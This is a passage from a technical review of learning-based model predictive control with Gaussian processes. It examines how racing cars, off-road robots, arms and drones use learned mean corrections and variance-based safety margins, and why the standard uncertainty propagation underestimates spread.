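A region with $n$ straight sides needs a larger factor if $p$ is to apply to all the sides together. By Boole's inequality, each side can be assigned an equal share $(1-p)/n$ of the permitted risk, so each needs the level $1 - (1-p)/n$. With four sides and $p = 0.95$, the level is 0.9875 and the factor is 2.24. The preprint misprints the level as $p/n$, which would give a level of 0.2375 and a factor of −0.71, moving the walls outwards. The formula for box-shaped error regions has the same misprint, but neither experiment in the paper uses these formulas. Hewing and colleagues warn that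 dividing the risk among the sides can be too conservative, and suggest limiting the risk at each side separately.

The first test of the method used a simulated underwater vehicle whose pitch was not allowed to fall more than 10 degrees below a changing reference. The GP started without real data and took in a new point every five steps. The prediction included a feedback law, and each constraint allowed a 2.28 per cent risk of violation, which corresponds to a margin of two standard deviations. The GP controller kept to the pitch limit, but a linear MPC controller with no learned model broke it at both reference changes shown. The linear controller did this even though its penalty for violations was large enough to enforce the limit whenever its own model allowed.

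### Twenty laps with each controller

The nominal model of the miniature car merges each pair of wheels into one and describes the tyre forces with a simplified standard formula. It predicts position, heading, two velocities and the yaw rate. Position and heading follow by geometry from the velocities and the yaw rate, so the GP corrects only those three, and it takes them, the motor command and the steering angle as inputs. The objective rewards progress along the track, so the optimiser pushes every plan towards the edge, and the margin determines how close the car gets.

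The nominal model fitted the car poorly. Over 20 laps the car drove erratically and had several small collisions with the track boundary. Hewing and colleagues trained the GP on 325 data points from this driving and ran another 20 laps.

| | Nominal controller | GP controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
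| Average solve time | 18.2 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Solves under 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap time fell by almost 7 per cent, and nearly all the recurring faults in the car's racing line disappeared. The nominal controller reached higher top speeds but often had trouble braking for slow corners.

Surprisingly, the controller with the more complicated model also finished its calculations on time more often. This is partly because it uses a sparse GP with only 10 inducing points, which are artificial inputs that summarise the data. The computation needed for a variance grows with the square of the number of points, so using 10 points instead of 325 cuts it roughly a thousandfold. The controller places the points along its previous plan, where it will soon need accurate predictions. The nominal controller was late mainly when it had to make large changes to its plan, which happened often.

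### What the controller leaves out

To meet the 20-millisecond limit and avoid excessive caution, Hewing and colleagues took several shortcuts. The prediction contains no feedback law, so its spread does not account for the corrections the car will make. The margin applies to the first 20 of the 30 steps, and for the last ten only the predicted mean has to be on the track. A mean exactly on the boundary meets that requirement, although the car then has about an even chance of being off the track under the Gaussian. The controller also computes the variances from the previous plan and holds them fixed while it optimises the new one.

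The track constraint applies to a two-dimensional position, so the margin comes from an error ellipse instead of a half-space. The controller encloses the ellipse in a circle of radius $\sqrt{c\,\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance along the ellipse's longest axis and $c$ is a chi-squared value that sets the probability level. The circle applies the largest spread in every direction, so a car with standard deviations of 10 and 3 cm keeps a margin based on the 10 cm deviation even from a wall alongside it.

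Hewing and colleagues set $c = 1$. In two dimensions, after rescaling the ellipse to a unit circle, a Gaussian error falls inside it with probability

$$\int_0^{\sqrt{c}} r\, e^{-r^2/2}\, dr = 1 - e^{-c/2},$$

which is $1 - e^{-1/2}$, or about 39 per cent, for $c = 1$. A nominal level of 95 per cent needs $c = 5.99$ and a margin 2.45 times as wide. The 39 per cent is a lower bound, since many errors outside the circle point away from the wall. If the edge is nearly straight, a margin of one standard deviation keeps the car on the right side of it with a probability of at least 84 per cent under the Gaussian. But one chance in six of leaving the track at a single step would be no basis for a safety claim either. The margin is a tuning setting that trades speed against distance from the edge.

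Hewing's thesis, *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems* (2020), similarly presents the racing controller as a practical method with an approximate description of uncertainty, while its proofs that chance constraints hold in operation cover only linear systems.

### A better model or a wider margin

The one-step error compares the predicted mean with the state the car reaches and does not directly involve the variance, so its fall from 0.73 to 0.33 is evidence of a better mean model. The lap times are harder to interpret, because the GP controller both predicted the car's motion more accurately and kept a margin from the edge. Hewing and colleagues credit both changes, but none of their runs separates their effects. The nominal controller also missed its 20-millisecond deadline in almost a quarter of its solves, and the late plans may have contributed to its erratic driving.

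A later simulation comes closer to separating the effects. *L4acados* (Lahr, Näf and colleagues, 2024) presents software that connects learned models written in Python to acados, a fast solver for MPC. In the simulation, the nominal model of a miniature car overestimated the tyres' grip and assumed rear-wheel drive, although the car has four-wheel drive. Each controller drove the car for 100 simulated seconds.

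| Mean model | Margin from the GP's variance | Laps | Left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none | 20.4 | yes |
| Nominal, with a GP that has no data | yes | 15.7 | no |
| GP with 400 data points | yes | 19.4 | no |
| Exact | none | 20.3 | no |

A GP without data adds nothing to the mean, so the first two rows differ only in the margin. The margin kept a car with a bad model on the track but cut its progress by 23 per cent. Adding data to the GP recovered most of the lost speed, but data both improve the mean and shrink the margin, so the rise from 15.7 to 19.4 laps again combines the two effects. The comparison lacks a controller that uses the GP's mean and ignores its variance. A car with an exact model stayed on the track without any margin from a GP, which suggests that such a controller might have stayed on too. In that case, Hewing and colleagues' improvement could owe more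 to the mean than to the propagated uncertainty.

In addition to the GP's margin, Lahr and colleagues added a safety strip along the track edge, with a width set independently of the GP, to allow for delays, incomplete optimisation and effects missing from the model.

### Full-size racing and outdated variances

Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing*, applied the approach to a full-size driverless racing car built for the Formula Student competition. Their GP learns while the car drives. The controller keeps a dictionary of 300 data points, chosen from the incoming measurements by how much information they add. Kabzan and colleagues report that lap times fell by 10 per cent while the car stayed safe. The results show that the method can handle a heavier, faster car and a changing data set, but "safe" here describes only what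 happened in the test drives.

The full-size car's controller also took its variances from the previous plan. Lahr, Zanelli and colleagues (2022) show in *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* that when the reference changes suddenly, the new plan may pass through states where the dynamics differ and the old variances no longer apply. The optimiser then returns a plan that satisfies the outdated margins but violates the correct ones.

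In the slip model, for example, suppose that at some step the old plan reached $z = 0$, where the GP's variance is 0.09, and the new plan reaches $z = 3$, where it is 1.00. If we count only the GP's variance at that step, a 95 per cent constraint needs a margin of 1.64 at the new position, but the controller would apply 0.50.

The obvious remedy, letting the optimiser choose the means, inputs and covariances together, requires a lot of computation. A state with $n$ variables has a covariance matrix with $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries. For the nine-state, three-input car model in *L4acados*, this raises the number of unknowns at each step from 12 to 57. Computation grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, and therefore with $n^6$. Doubling the number of states then multiplies the computation by about 64, compared with 8 if the covariances stay outside the optimisation.

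### Zero-order optimisation

Lahr and colleagues keep the covariances outside the optimisation problem but update them within each planning cycle. Their method builds on sequential quadratic programming, which solves a difficult optimisation problem by improving a guess through a series of simpler quadratic problems. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the Taylor recursion along the current guess at the means and inputs to get new covariances, updates the margins, and solves a quadratic problem for better means and inputs. It repeats this until the plan stops changing. The method is called "zero-order" because the quadratic problem treats the new covariances as if they did not depend on the plan.

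Once the iterations converge, the covariances match the plan, so the plan satisfies the correct tightened constraints. It is usually not the best such plan, because the optimiser does not account for how route and speed affect the uncertainty. The car slows down when wide margins force it onto the centre line, but the controller does not slow it down to make its motion more predictable, or favour areas because they have more data. The controllers that use variances from the previous plan have the same limitation.

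The convergence proof holds near a solution if the kernel is twice continuously differentiable, as the squared-exponential kernel is, and if the process noise and the GP's variance there are small enough. The theorem gives no simple threshold for "small enough". A converged plan is feasible only for the approximate problem, which uses linearisation and Gaussian approximations, and the proof doesn't cover whether the car will stay on the track.

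Lahr and colleagues measured the time saved on a simulated hanging chain of masses and springs that had to settle without touching a wall. With 39 state variables, an iteration took about a thousandth of the time needed to optimise the covariances directly. The comparison favoured the direct method, because it ran without data and so avoided most of the GP calculations. For the larger systems, moving the GP calculations to a graphics processor made each iteration a further five to ten times faster.

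Later controllers simplify the method further by also ignoring how the margin formula changes with the plan. *L4acados* does this, and so does *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process* (2026), which finds that linearisation and Gaussian constraints alone often don't make a controller fast enough to run in real time.

### From simulation to a lane change

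There is rarely time on a car for the iterations to converge. In the racing simulation, Lahr and colleagues' solver took 239 milliseconds on average to converge with 400 data points, so they slowed simulated time to allow for it. Running one iteration per cycle took 12 milliseconds. However, the zero-order method is then the same as using the variances from the previous plan, so the guarantee of a feasible plan at convergence does not apply.

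Fixing the variances made little difference on the simulated track. When both methods ran to convergence, the zero-order controller completed 20.1 laps and the controller with fixed variances completed 20.2. A car that follows a fixed track and replans at short intervals seldom changes its plan abruptly, so racing is a mild test of outdated variances. An obstacle that appears suddenly would be a harder test.

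The simulation also shows that using few inducing points, as advised earlier, does not always save time. Ten inducing points, moved along the plan at every cycle, took 35.5 milliseconds, three times as long as the exact GP with all 400 data points. Moving the inducing points requires a new matrix factorisation each cycle, while the exact GP can reuse one computed in advance.

Lahr and colleagues then ran the single-iteration controller on a real car at 1:24 scale. Without data, the controller kept wide margins and the car stayed near the centre line. With 400 points from that cautious drive, it drove faster and took sharper corners. A third version learned as it drove, using at most 100 points, and moved from a cautious line in the first lap to an aggressive one by the sixth. The variance is useful here because it lets the controller start slowly with a poor model and speed up as data arrive,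 although the stated probability is not guaranteed to hold.

The last test used a full-size research vehicle in a double lane change at 30 kilometres per hour. The plan covered two seconds in 20 steps, and the path constraint had a nominal level of 95 per cent. With the nominal model alone, the vehicle tracked the path poorly and made heavy demands on its actuators. Lahr and colleagues fitted a GP to 136 points from the driven path and repeated the manoeuvre. The vehicle then followed the path accurately with gentler commands, and computation took an average of 8.2 of the 20 milliseconds available.

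They observe that the predicted uncertainty is largest at the end of the plan, where the wide margin acts much like a small terminal set. This may help to stabilise the vehicle, but a proof would also need a backup controller, which the margin does not provide. The 95 per cent intervals lay mostly, but not entirely, within the path limits, so even the planner's own predictions did not meet the constraint everywhere.

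## Off-road robots, arms and quadrotors: sigma points, or no propagation

The race-car tests could not separate the effect of a better model from that of a safety margin, because the GP provided both. Three path-following controllers from a University of Toronto group come closer to separating them. All three use a GP to correct a simple vehicle model, and they differ mainly in how they use the GP's variance. The first ignores it, the second uses it to plan for a bad case, and the third uses it to keep a margin from hard limits.

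### A mean correction on three robots

*Learning-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control to Improve Vision-based Mobile Robot Path Tracking* (Ostafew, Schoellig and colleagues, 2015) describes the first controller. An operator drives the robot along a path once while a camera records landmarks. The robot then repeats the path on its own, using the camera and the recorded landmarks to estimate its position. Each pass gives the GP more data on how the robot's motion differs from the model's predictions.

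The nominal model assumes that the robot reaches its commanded speed and turn rate immediately, but heavy vehicles take time to respond. The GP therefore has the previous velocity and command among its inputs, so that it can learn this delay along with the effects of the ground. Three robots weighing between 50 and 600 kg, with two types of steering, used the same nominal model. They drove over 3 km in total, at 0.35 to 1.2 metres per second, and reduced their tracking errors with experience.

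The planner adds the GP's mean to the nominal model and does not use the variance. Instead, a separate speed scheduler makes the robot drive cautiously. For the first pass, it sets a speed at which tracking errors are tolerable. It then adjusts the speed along the path according to the tracking errors and the quality of the position estimates on earlier passes. The paper says that it does not explicitly address robustness.

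The two-wheeled path follower in Wang and Zhang's tutorial is also a mean-only controller, and its optimisation places no limits on the state. They separate mean-only controllers from those that propagate a covariance and use it to tighten constraints, because the two types support different claims about safety.

### Sigma points

The other two Toronto controllers need a predicted spread, and they compute it with sigma points, a small set of chosen inputs that stands in for the whole distribution. The method is also called the unscented transform. Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot (2015), in *Conservative to Confident*, stack the predicted state mean $m_k$ and the GP's mean correction $\mu(m_k, u_k)$ into one vector $\zeta$ of length $L$. Its covariance matrix $P$ has the state covariance $\Sigma_k$ in one diagonal block, the GP's variance at the mean in the other, and zeros elsewhere. If $RR^\top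 = P$ and $r_i$ is the $i$-th column of $R$, the $2L+1$ sigma points are

$$\zeta^{(0)} = \zeta, \qquad \zeta^{(i)} = \zeta + \sqrt{L+\gamma}\; r_i, \qquad \zeta^{(i+L)} = \zeta - \sqrt{L+\gamma}\; r_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $\gamma$ is a tuning parameter. Each point consists of a state $\chi^{(i)}$ and a correction $\delta^{(i)}$. The method passes every point through the nominal model and takes weighted averages:

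$$\chi_+^{(i)} = f(\chi^{(i)}, u_k) + \delta^{(i)}, \qquad m_{k+1} = \sum_i w_i\, \chi_+^{(i)}, \qquad \Sigma_{k+1} = \sum_i w_i\, (\chi_+^{(i)} - m_{k+1})(\chi_+^{(i)} - m_{k+1})^\top .$$

The central point has weight $\gamma/(L+\gamma)$, and each of the others has weight $1/(2(L+\gamma))$. The Toronto robots have three state variables (two for position and one for heading), and each has a correction, so $L = 6$ and there are 13 points.

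In a smaller example, the state consists of the lateral error and the heading error, and the robot drives one metre per step without turning. Its next lateral error is the old one plus the sine of the heading error plus the slip. The lateral error has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 metres, the heading error has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 radians, and the two are uncorrelated. The GP predicts a slip of 0.05 metres with standard deviation 0.1. It corrects only the lateral error, so $L = 3$ and there are seven points. Setting $\gamma = 1$ places the outer points two standard deviations from the centre and gives the centre a weight of 1/4 and each outer point a weight of 1/8.

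The central point gives a next lateral error of 0.53 metres. Changing the old lateral error by 0.2 in either direction gives 0.73 and 0.33, and changing the slip by 0.2 gives the same pair. The two remaining points have headings of 1.1 and −0.1 radians, and give 0.94 and −0.05. The weighted averages are close to the exact values:

| Method | Mean lateral error (m) | Variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma points | 0.508 | 0.083 |
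| Linearisation | 0.529 | 0.089 |
| Exact, for this Gaussian input | 0.508 | 0.084 |

Linearisation overestimates the mean because the tangent keeps a constant slope while the sine curve flattens as the heading error grows. The sigma points also give a covariance of 0.074 between the new lateral error and the heading, a correlation of 0.86. A robot that has drifted far to one side is probably still pointing that way, so the next step will carry it further.

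The method treats the GP much more crudely. It computes the slip mean and variance at the predicted mean state and uses them for all seven points. The robot at −0.2 metres therefore has the same expected slip as the robot at +0.2, even if only one of them is on gravel. For a linear nominal model, the method reduces to the mean-equivalent recursion from the race-car section and makes the same errors. Evaluating the GP separately at each point would capture the change in slip but would require many more GP evaluations in every planning cycle. The method also adds new GP variance at every step, so it keeps the independence assumption.

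### Planning for a bad case

The controller in *Conservative to Confident* uses the predicted spread to construct eight pessimistic state sequences. Each sequence shifts every state variable three standard deviations up or down and keeps the same combination of directions for the whole horizon. The planner chooses the steering commands that minimise the cost of the worst sequence. The fixed directions mimic a model error that persists from step to step, but the size of the shift still depends on the independence assumption.

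Ostafew and colleagues compared this controller with their mean-only one on a 50 kg robot that repeated a short path five times at 0.5 metres per second. In the hardest part of the path, the error in the nominal turn rate was nearly half as large as the command. The worst-case controller reduced the maximum lateral and heading errors by up to 30 per cent and needed only 5 to 10 per cent more computation. The improvement was greatest in the early trials, when the GP had little data.

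Both controllers used a GP mean, so this test is some evidence that the variance itself helps. But the benefit was more accurate tracking, which may have come from the worst-case objective making the robot steer harder against deviations. A mean-only controller with a heavier penalty on tracking error might have done the same, but the test did not include one. The paper describes the controller as guaranteeing stability but gives no proof. The optimisation also has no state limits, so the robot can leave its permitted corridor whenever doing so minimises the objective.

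### Hard limits on concrete, gravel and grass

The third controller, from 2016, adds such limits. It requires the predicted mean, plus or minus three standard deviations, to stay within bounds on the lateral and heading errors. It also chooses the robot's speed, so it can help meet the bounds by slowing the robot, which reduces the drift at each step.

The Toronto group tested this controller against two others with the same kind of learned model and the same objective. One had no state limits, and the other applied the limits only to the predicted mean.

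| Controller | 50 kg robot on smooth concrete, 3 trials | 900 kg robot on loose ground, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | broke the lateral limit in turns in the first trial | fastest at first, with the largest lateral errors |
| Limits on the mean only | smaller errors, but still broke the limit in the first trial | slower, but broke limits in every trial |
| Limits with a three-sigma margin | kept the limits in all trials | kept the limits in all trials, at the cost of longer travel times |

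The last two rows separate the two benefits most clearly, because both controllers learn a mean correction and account for the limits, and they differ mainly in the margin. On concrete, the reported violations occurred before the robot had learned anything about the path. The margin made the robot drive at about 0.5 metres per second during that first trial, roughly half its top speed, and it sped up as data accumulated.

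The robot needed the margin for longer on loose ground. It was heavy and dug ruts, so the disturbances changed from one trial to the next and the learned mean was always somewhat out of date. With the margin, the robot got safely through one turn with deep ruts and wheel slip every time.

These results show that some margin was needed, but not that three sigma-point standard deviations was the right width. The group notes that the tracking errors stayed relatively far from the limits, so the margin was probably wider than necessary. A fixed-width margin along the edge of the corridor might have prevented the same violations, though it would not have shrunk as the robot learned.

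In the longest test, the 900 kg robot drove five laps of a 900-metre loop over grass, dirt, pavement and side slopes, between trees and buildings. It drove at up to 2 metres per second, stayed within its limits throughout, and cut its travel time by almost half. Its lateral errors ranged more widely in the later laps because the shrinking margin let it use more of the corridor. These laps make up 4.5 km of the slightly more than 5 km that the controller drove in all its tests. Only the controller with the margin drove the loop, so most of the distance provides no evidence on whether the margin was needed.

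The group calls the result guaranteed constraint satisfaction, but the three-sigma band is only as reliable as the GP and the Gaussian approximation. They give the example of a robot that learned a path in summer and would probably be overconfident on its first drive through snow. The GP has many measurements from the same place and speed, so its variance is small, and nothing in its input indicates that the surface has changed. An operator chose the path and its clearances in advance because the robot had no obstacle detection. The group measured the tracking errors with the robot's own camera system, so an error in its position estimate would affect the measured result as well as the steering.

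### A compliant arm and fast drones

In other systems, the reported gains come largely or entirely from the mean prediction. Carron, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Trajectory Tracking With a Robotic Arm*, control a six-joint arm with springs in its joints. The springs make the arm safer and cheaper than a stiff industrial arm, but harder to position accurately. An inner control loop uses a physical model to cancel the arm's known dynamics. If the model were exact, each joint would then respond to commands like a free mass, independently of the others. A GP trained in advance learns the remaining error, and a Kalman filter, which estimates hidden quantities from noisy measurements, tracks any constant offset that the GP misses.

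The controller propagates the GP's variance, using the Taylor recursion and the Gaussian margin described for the race cars. But the variance only tightens the limits on joint positions and velocities, and the objective in the experiments uses only the predicted mean. As long as the arm stays away from its tightened limits, the controller gives the same commands as a mean-only controller. The horizon is also short, at 50 steps of one millisecond each, so model errors have little time to accumulate.

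Carron and colleagues compared their controller's tracking errors on the first three joints with those of several other controllers. On a smooth test trajectory, its error was about a third that of an MPC controller with offset estimation but no GP, and about half that of a carefully tuned PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. On a figure-eight trajectory, its error was 28 per cent lower than the MPC controller's and 44 per cent lower than the PID controller's. There, the GP supplied most of the correction to the second joint and the Kalman filter made the finer adjustments.

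These are large improvements in accuracy, but the paper does not report how often the arm reached or broke a limit, so they provide no evidence about the margin. The researchers tuned the GP's parameters by hand until the arm tracked well. Those parameters also determine the variance, which can be the wrong size even when the arm tracks well.

In *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors*, Guillem Torrente and colleagues (2021) control a four-rotor drone without propagating uncertainty. They use GPs to learn the aerodynamic forces that a basic flight model omits. The planner uses the GPs' mean as a correction but keeps no margin based on their variance. They report up to 70 per cent lower tracking error at high speed, in tests that reached 14 metres per second. But such a planner gives the same weight to a correction extrapolated to an unfamiliar speed as to one based on many measurements, which is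 a serious weakness for a drone flying close to obstacles.

### Gaussian processes against local linear regression

A margin can also fail because the learned variance is wrong before any propagation begins. McKinnon and Schoellig tested this in *Learning Probabilistic Models for Safe Predictive Control in Unknown Environments* by running the same robust MPC controller with two learned models, a GP with fixed kernel parameters and a Bayesian linear regression. The regression predicts the robot's acceleration as a weighted sum of its current and commanded speeds, and does the same for its turning. It estimates both the weights and the noise variance from data.

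With fixed kernel parameters, the GP's variance does not depend on the measured values, whereas the regression's noise variance is roughly the average squared error of its fit, with more weight on relevant data. If typical errors grow from 0.05 to 0.20, the regression's estimated variance eventually rises from 0.0025 to 0.04 and the corresponding margin quadruples. McKinnon and Schoellig illustrate this with a curve that starts to oscillate rapidly outside the initial training range. After both models receive data from the new range, their means are similar and miss the oscillation, but only the regression's error bars widen to cover it.

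They then drove a 900 kg robot around a 43-metre muddy track. They planned three runs at each target speed and allowed a lateral error of up to one metre.

| Model | Data for the kernel parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First GP | driving at 1.0 m/s | failed in run 6, at a target of 1.5 m/s |
| Second GP | driving at 1.0 to 2.5 m/s | failed in run 7, at a target of 2.0 m/s |
| Linear regression | not applicable | completed all 12 runs, up to a target of 2.5 m/s |

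The second GP failed on its first run at a new speed. It used only data from earlier runs, all of them slower, whereas the regression also learned from the run in progress. McKinnon and Schoellig think this delay in using new data probably caused the failure. With the regression, the robot's average speed levelled off at about 1.09 metres per second even when the target was 2.5, which they take as a sign that the uncertainty estimate was limiting its speed.

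They also checked the calibration of the multi-step predictions directly, which few of these studies do. They divided each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation and took the root mean square over the planning horizon. A value near 1 means the predicted spread is about right, and a larger value means it is too narrow. At the highest target speed, the regression's value stayed near 1, while the second GP made larger errors and was more overconfident.

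This is a strong reason to check the variance against observed errors, but it does not show that linear regression is generally better than a GP. The regression had more recent data, could update its noise estimate and used a different nominal model, and the experiment did not test these advantages separately. A GP that learned during the run and refitted its parameters might have done much better. The regression also still relies on the independence assumption. Its weights describe one fixed but unknown vehicle, but the recursion adds their uncertainty at each step as if it were new and ignores the correlation that earlier steps created between the weights and the state.

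## A one-dimensional system whose predicted uncertainty is too small

PILCO, the race cars and the Toronto robots with margins all rely on the independence assumption, which means their predictions add the model's uncertainty at every step as if it were new. Experiments on robots cannot easily show the effect, because nobody knows the true dynamics and other errors interfere. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) isolate the effect in a system with a single state variable, for which the correct answer is easy to compute.

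### One offset or twenty

At every step, the state loses 5 per cent of its value and receives two pushes:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + w_k .$$

The term $w_k$ is process noise, and $\theta$ is an unknown offset with mean zero. In one version of the system, $\theta$ keeps the same value for the whole run, like the pull of a misaligned wheel. In the other, it takes a new random value at every step, like a gust of wind.

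The two versions are indistinguishable over a single step, because from a known state $x_k$ both predict a next state with mean $0.95\,x_k$ and the same variance. Standard propagation builds its longer predictions entirely from these one-step predictions, so the longer predictions are also the same for both versions, and they are correct only for the gusts.

Hewing and colleagues simulate 20,000 trajectories of each system and plot the spread. The numbers below come from a separate calculation using the equation above, with the offset and the noise each having variance 1 and the state starting at a known value of zero.

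A constant offset contributes to $x_{20}$ once for every step, with weights $1, 0.95, 0.95^2$ and so on. The weights sum to 12.83, so the offset contributes a variance of $12.83^2 = 164.6$. If the offset changes at every step, its contributions partly cancel, and the variance it adds is the sum of the squared weights, 8.9. The noise adds another 8.9 in both cases. The true variance with a constant offset is therefore 173.6, while the standard method predicts 17.9.

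| Steps ahead | True standard deviation | Predicted standard deviation | Violations with a margin of two predicted standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 12% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 19% |
| 20 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 26% |
| no limit | 20.3 | 4.5 | 33% |

The last column assumes a limit on one side only, placed exactly at the margin. A designer who accepts a 2.3 per cent risk at step 20 would actually face a 26 per cent risk. The example contains no other error, since the distributions are exactly Gaussian, the one-step variance is correct, and linearisation is exact for a linear system.

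The size of the error depends on how much of the one-step variance comes from uncertainty about the model. If data had reduced the offset's variance from 1 to 0.01, the true standard deviation after 20 steps would be 3.25 and the predicted one 3.00, and the 2.3 per cent risk would rise only to 3.2 per cent. The assumption causes the largest errors when the model is poor, which is also when the controller's margin matters most.

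### The missing entries of the covariance matrix

The same reasoning applies to any GP. Let the GP describe the whole transition, $x_{k+1} = g(x_k) + w_k$, with mean $\mu$, and let $k(x, x')$ now stand for the covariance between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ after any data have been taken into account. Hewing and colleagues write the distribution of a trajectory as

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{pmatrix} \mu(x_0) \\ \mu(x_1) \\ \mu(x_2) \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2 & k(x_0,x_1) & k(x_0,x_2) \\ k(x_1,x_0) & k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2 & k(x_1,x_2) \\ k(x_2,x_0) & k(x_2,x_1) & k(x_2,x_2)+\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}\right),$$

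and likewise for longer horizons. This is only an implicit description, because the states appear on both sides. The independence assumption replaces every entry off the diagonal with zero. If the state has several variables, each entry is itself a small matrix, and the result is a block-diagonal matrix.

For the constant offset, every $k(x_i, x_j)$ equals 1. The covariance matrix of the first three pushes, offset and noise together, and its diagonal approximation are

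$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pushes reach $x_3$ with weights 0.90, 0.95 and 1, so the variance of $x_3$ is 10.9 with the full covariance matrix and 5.4 with the diagonal one. After 20 steps the matrix has 400 entries, and the 380 off the diagonal contribute 155.7 of the 164.6 that the offset adds to the variance.

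In a GP with the squared-exponential kernel, the length scale $\sqrt{\eta}$ determines how large these entries are. Hewing and colleagues reproduce the constant offset with a length scale of 10 and the changing offset with a length scale of 0.1. Before any data arrive, the function's values at two states one unit apart have a correlation of 0.995 in the first case and practically zero in the second. The independence assumption is therefore reasonable for a system that moves many length scales in a single step, but robots with short time steps move only a small fraction of a length scale. Schneider noted in the 1990s, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, that successive model errors are highly correlated if the dynamics and the model are both smooth and the state moves only a short distance. He used the assumption anyway, to learn fast manoeuvres for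 a simulated cart balancing a pole. His controller never dropped the pole in its three trials, whereas one that treated the same initial model as exact dropped it when it started too far from the goal. Deisenroth and colleagues cite his paper when they acknowledge the same weakness in PILCO.

PILCO includes a covariance between the old state and its predicted change, but this covariance comes only from the slope of the mean prediction. It leaves out what can be inferred from the robot's position about the function that brought it there. Suppose the state in the constant-offset system has reached 8.4 after ten steps, one standard deviation above zero. The offset is then probably positive, with an expected value of 0.95, and will push the state in the same direction again, but the standard recursion still uses an expected offset of zero.

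### Sampling trajectories and functions

One remedy is to simulate many possible trajectories and make each one consistent with a single function. Drawing a complete random function from a GP is impossible in general, because the function has infinitely many values. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) notes that a finite trajectory needs only finitely many of them. The method draws $x_1$ from the GP's prediction at $x_0$, adds this transition to the data as if the robot had made it, and draws $x_2$ from the updated GP. It repeats this to the end of the horizon, then discards the simulated transitions and starts the next trajectory.

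If the first draw is $x_1 = 2$ in the earlier example of a constant offset with unit variances, the best estimate is that half of it comes from the offset and half from noise. The offset now has mean 1 and variance 0.5, so the next state has mean $0.95 \times 2 + 1 = 2.9$ and variance $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. Under the independence assumption, it would have mean 1.9 and variance 2. The offset thus becomes less uncertain within each trajectory, while the trajectories move further apart. Over all possible values of $x_1$, the correct variance of $x_2$ is $1.5 + 1.45^2 \times 2 = 5.7$, whereas the standard method gives 3.8.

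This procedure's only approximation comes from the finite number of samples, so Hewing and colleagues use the procedure as the ground truth for testing other methods. The conditioning also has a firm basis in work on GP state-space models, where the states are hidden. *Free-Form Variational Inference for Gaussian Process State-Space Models* (2023) builds its joint distribution the same way, conditioning each function value on the transitions before it.

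The drawback is that the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. A horizon of $T$ steps adds at most $T$ points to the data, and the 2019 paper on stochastic MPC describes the resulting computation as manageable for moderate horizons. *Exact Inference for Continuous-Time Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2023) calls the same step-by-step conditioning intractable for sampling trajectories. Both can be right because going from 20 evaluations of the function to 2,000 multiplies the cubic part of the computation by a million.

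The alternative is to draw an approximate function once and reuse it. A GP can be written as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions with random weights, $g(x) = \sum_j \theta_j \phi_j(x)$, though an exact representation may need infinitely many basis functions. With a finite number, one draw of the weights gives an explicit formula for a function, and each step of a trajectory simulated with it takes the same amount of computation. The weights stay fixed throughout the trajectory, so the model error does too. Cosines with random frequencies and phases are common basis functions for kernels such as the squared exponential. The 2023 paper on continuous-time dynamics uses them and adds a correction that fits each sampled function to the data.

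Hewing and colleagues needed only ten random cosines per function to produce a spread almost indistinguishable from the ground truth. But their examples are exceptionally simple, and they expect complex applications to need hundreds to a few thousand basis functions. A controller can also plan directly over such samples, and this approach has its own safety theory.

### Linearisation with the full covariance

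Sampling can be too slow for a controller that replans many times a second, so Hewing and colleagues also modify the Taylor recursion. Their version predicts the mean as before, $m_{k+1} = \mu(m_k)$, and uses the slopes of $\mu$ along that path to carry each error forward. But it also evaluates the GP's covariance between every pair of points on the path. With one state variable, the variance after $n$ steps is

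$$\mathrm{Var}(x_n) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_{ni}\,a_{nj}\,\big(k(m_i,m_j) + \sigma^2\delta_{ij}\big),$$

where $a_{ni}$ is the product of the slopes between step $i+1$ and step $n$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Dropping the terms with $i \ne j$ gives back the standard Taylor method. For the constant offset, the full sum gives the correct total variance of 173.6 after 20 steps. The computation grows with the square of the horizon instead of linearly, since 20 steps need 400 covariances (210 of them distinct) instead of 20. This is far cheaper than the repeated sampling of whole trajectories, and in the paper's two offset examples it is almost perfect.

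The approximation fails badly when the unknown quantity is a gain, as in $x_{k+1} = (0.95 + \theta)x_k + w_k$ with a constant $\theta$. A GP with a linear kernel describes this system, with the variance of the unknown part proportional to $x^2$. The predicted mean shrinks towards zero, where $\theta$ has little effect, so the local covariances also shrink towards zero. But for some possible values of $\theta$, the gain $0.95 + \theta$ exceeds 1 and the trajectory grows without limit.

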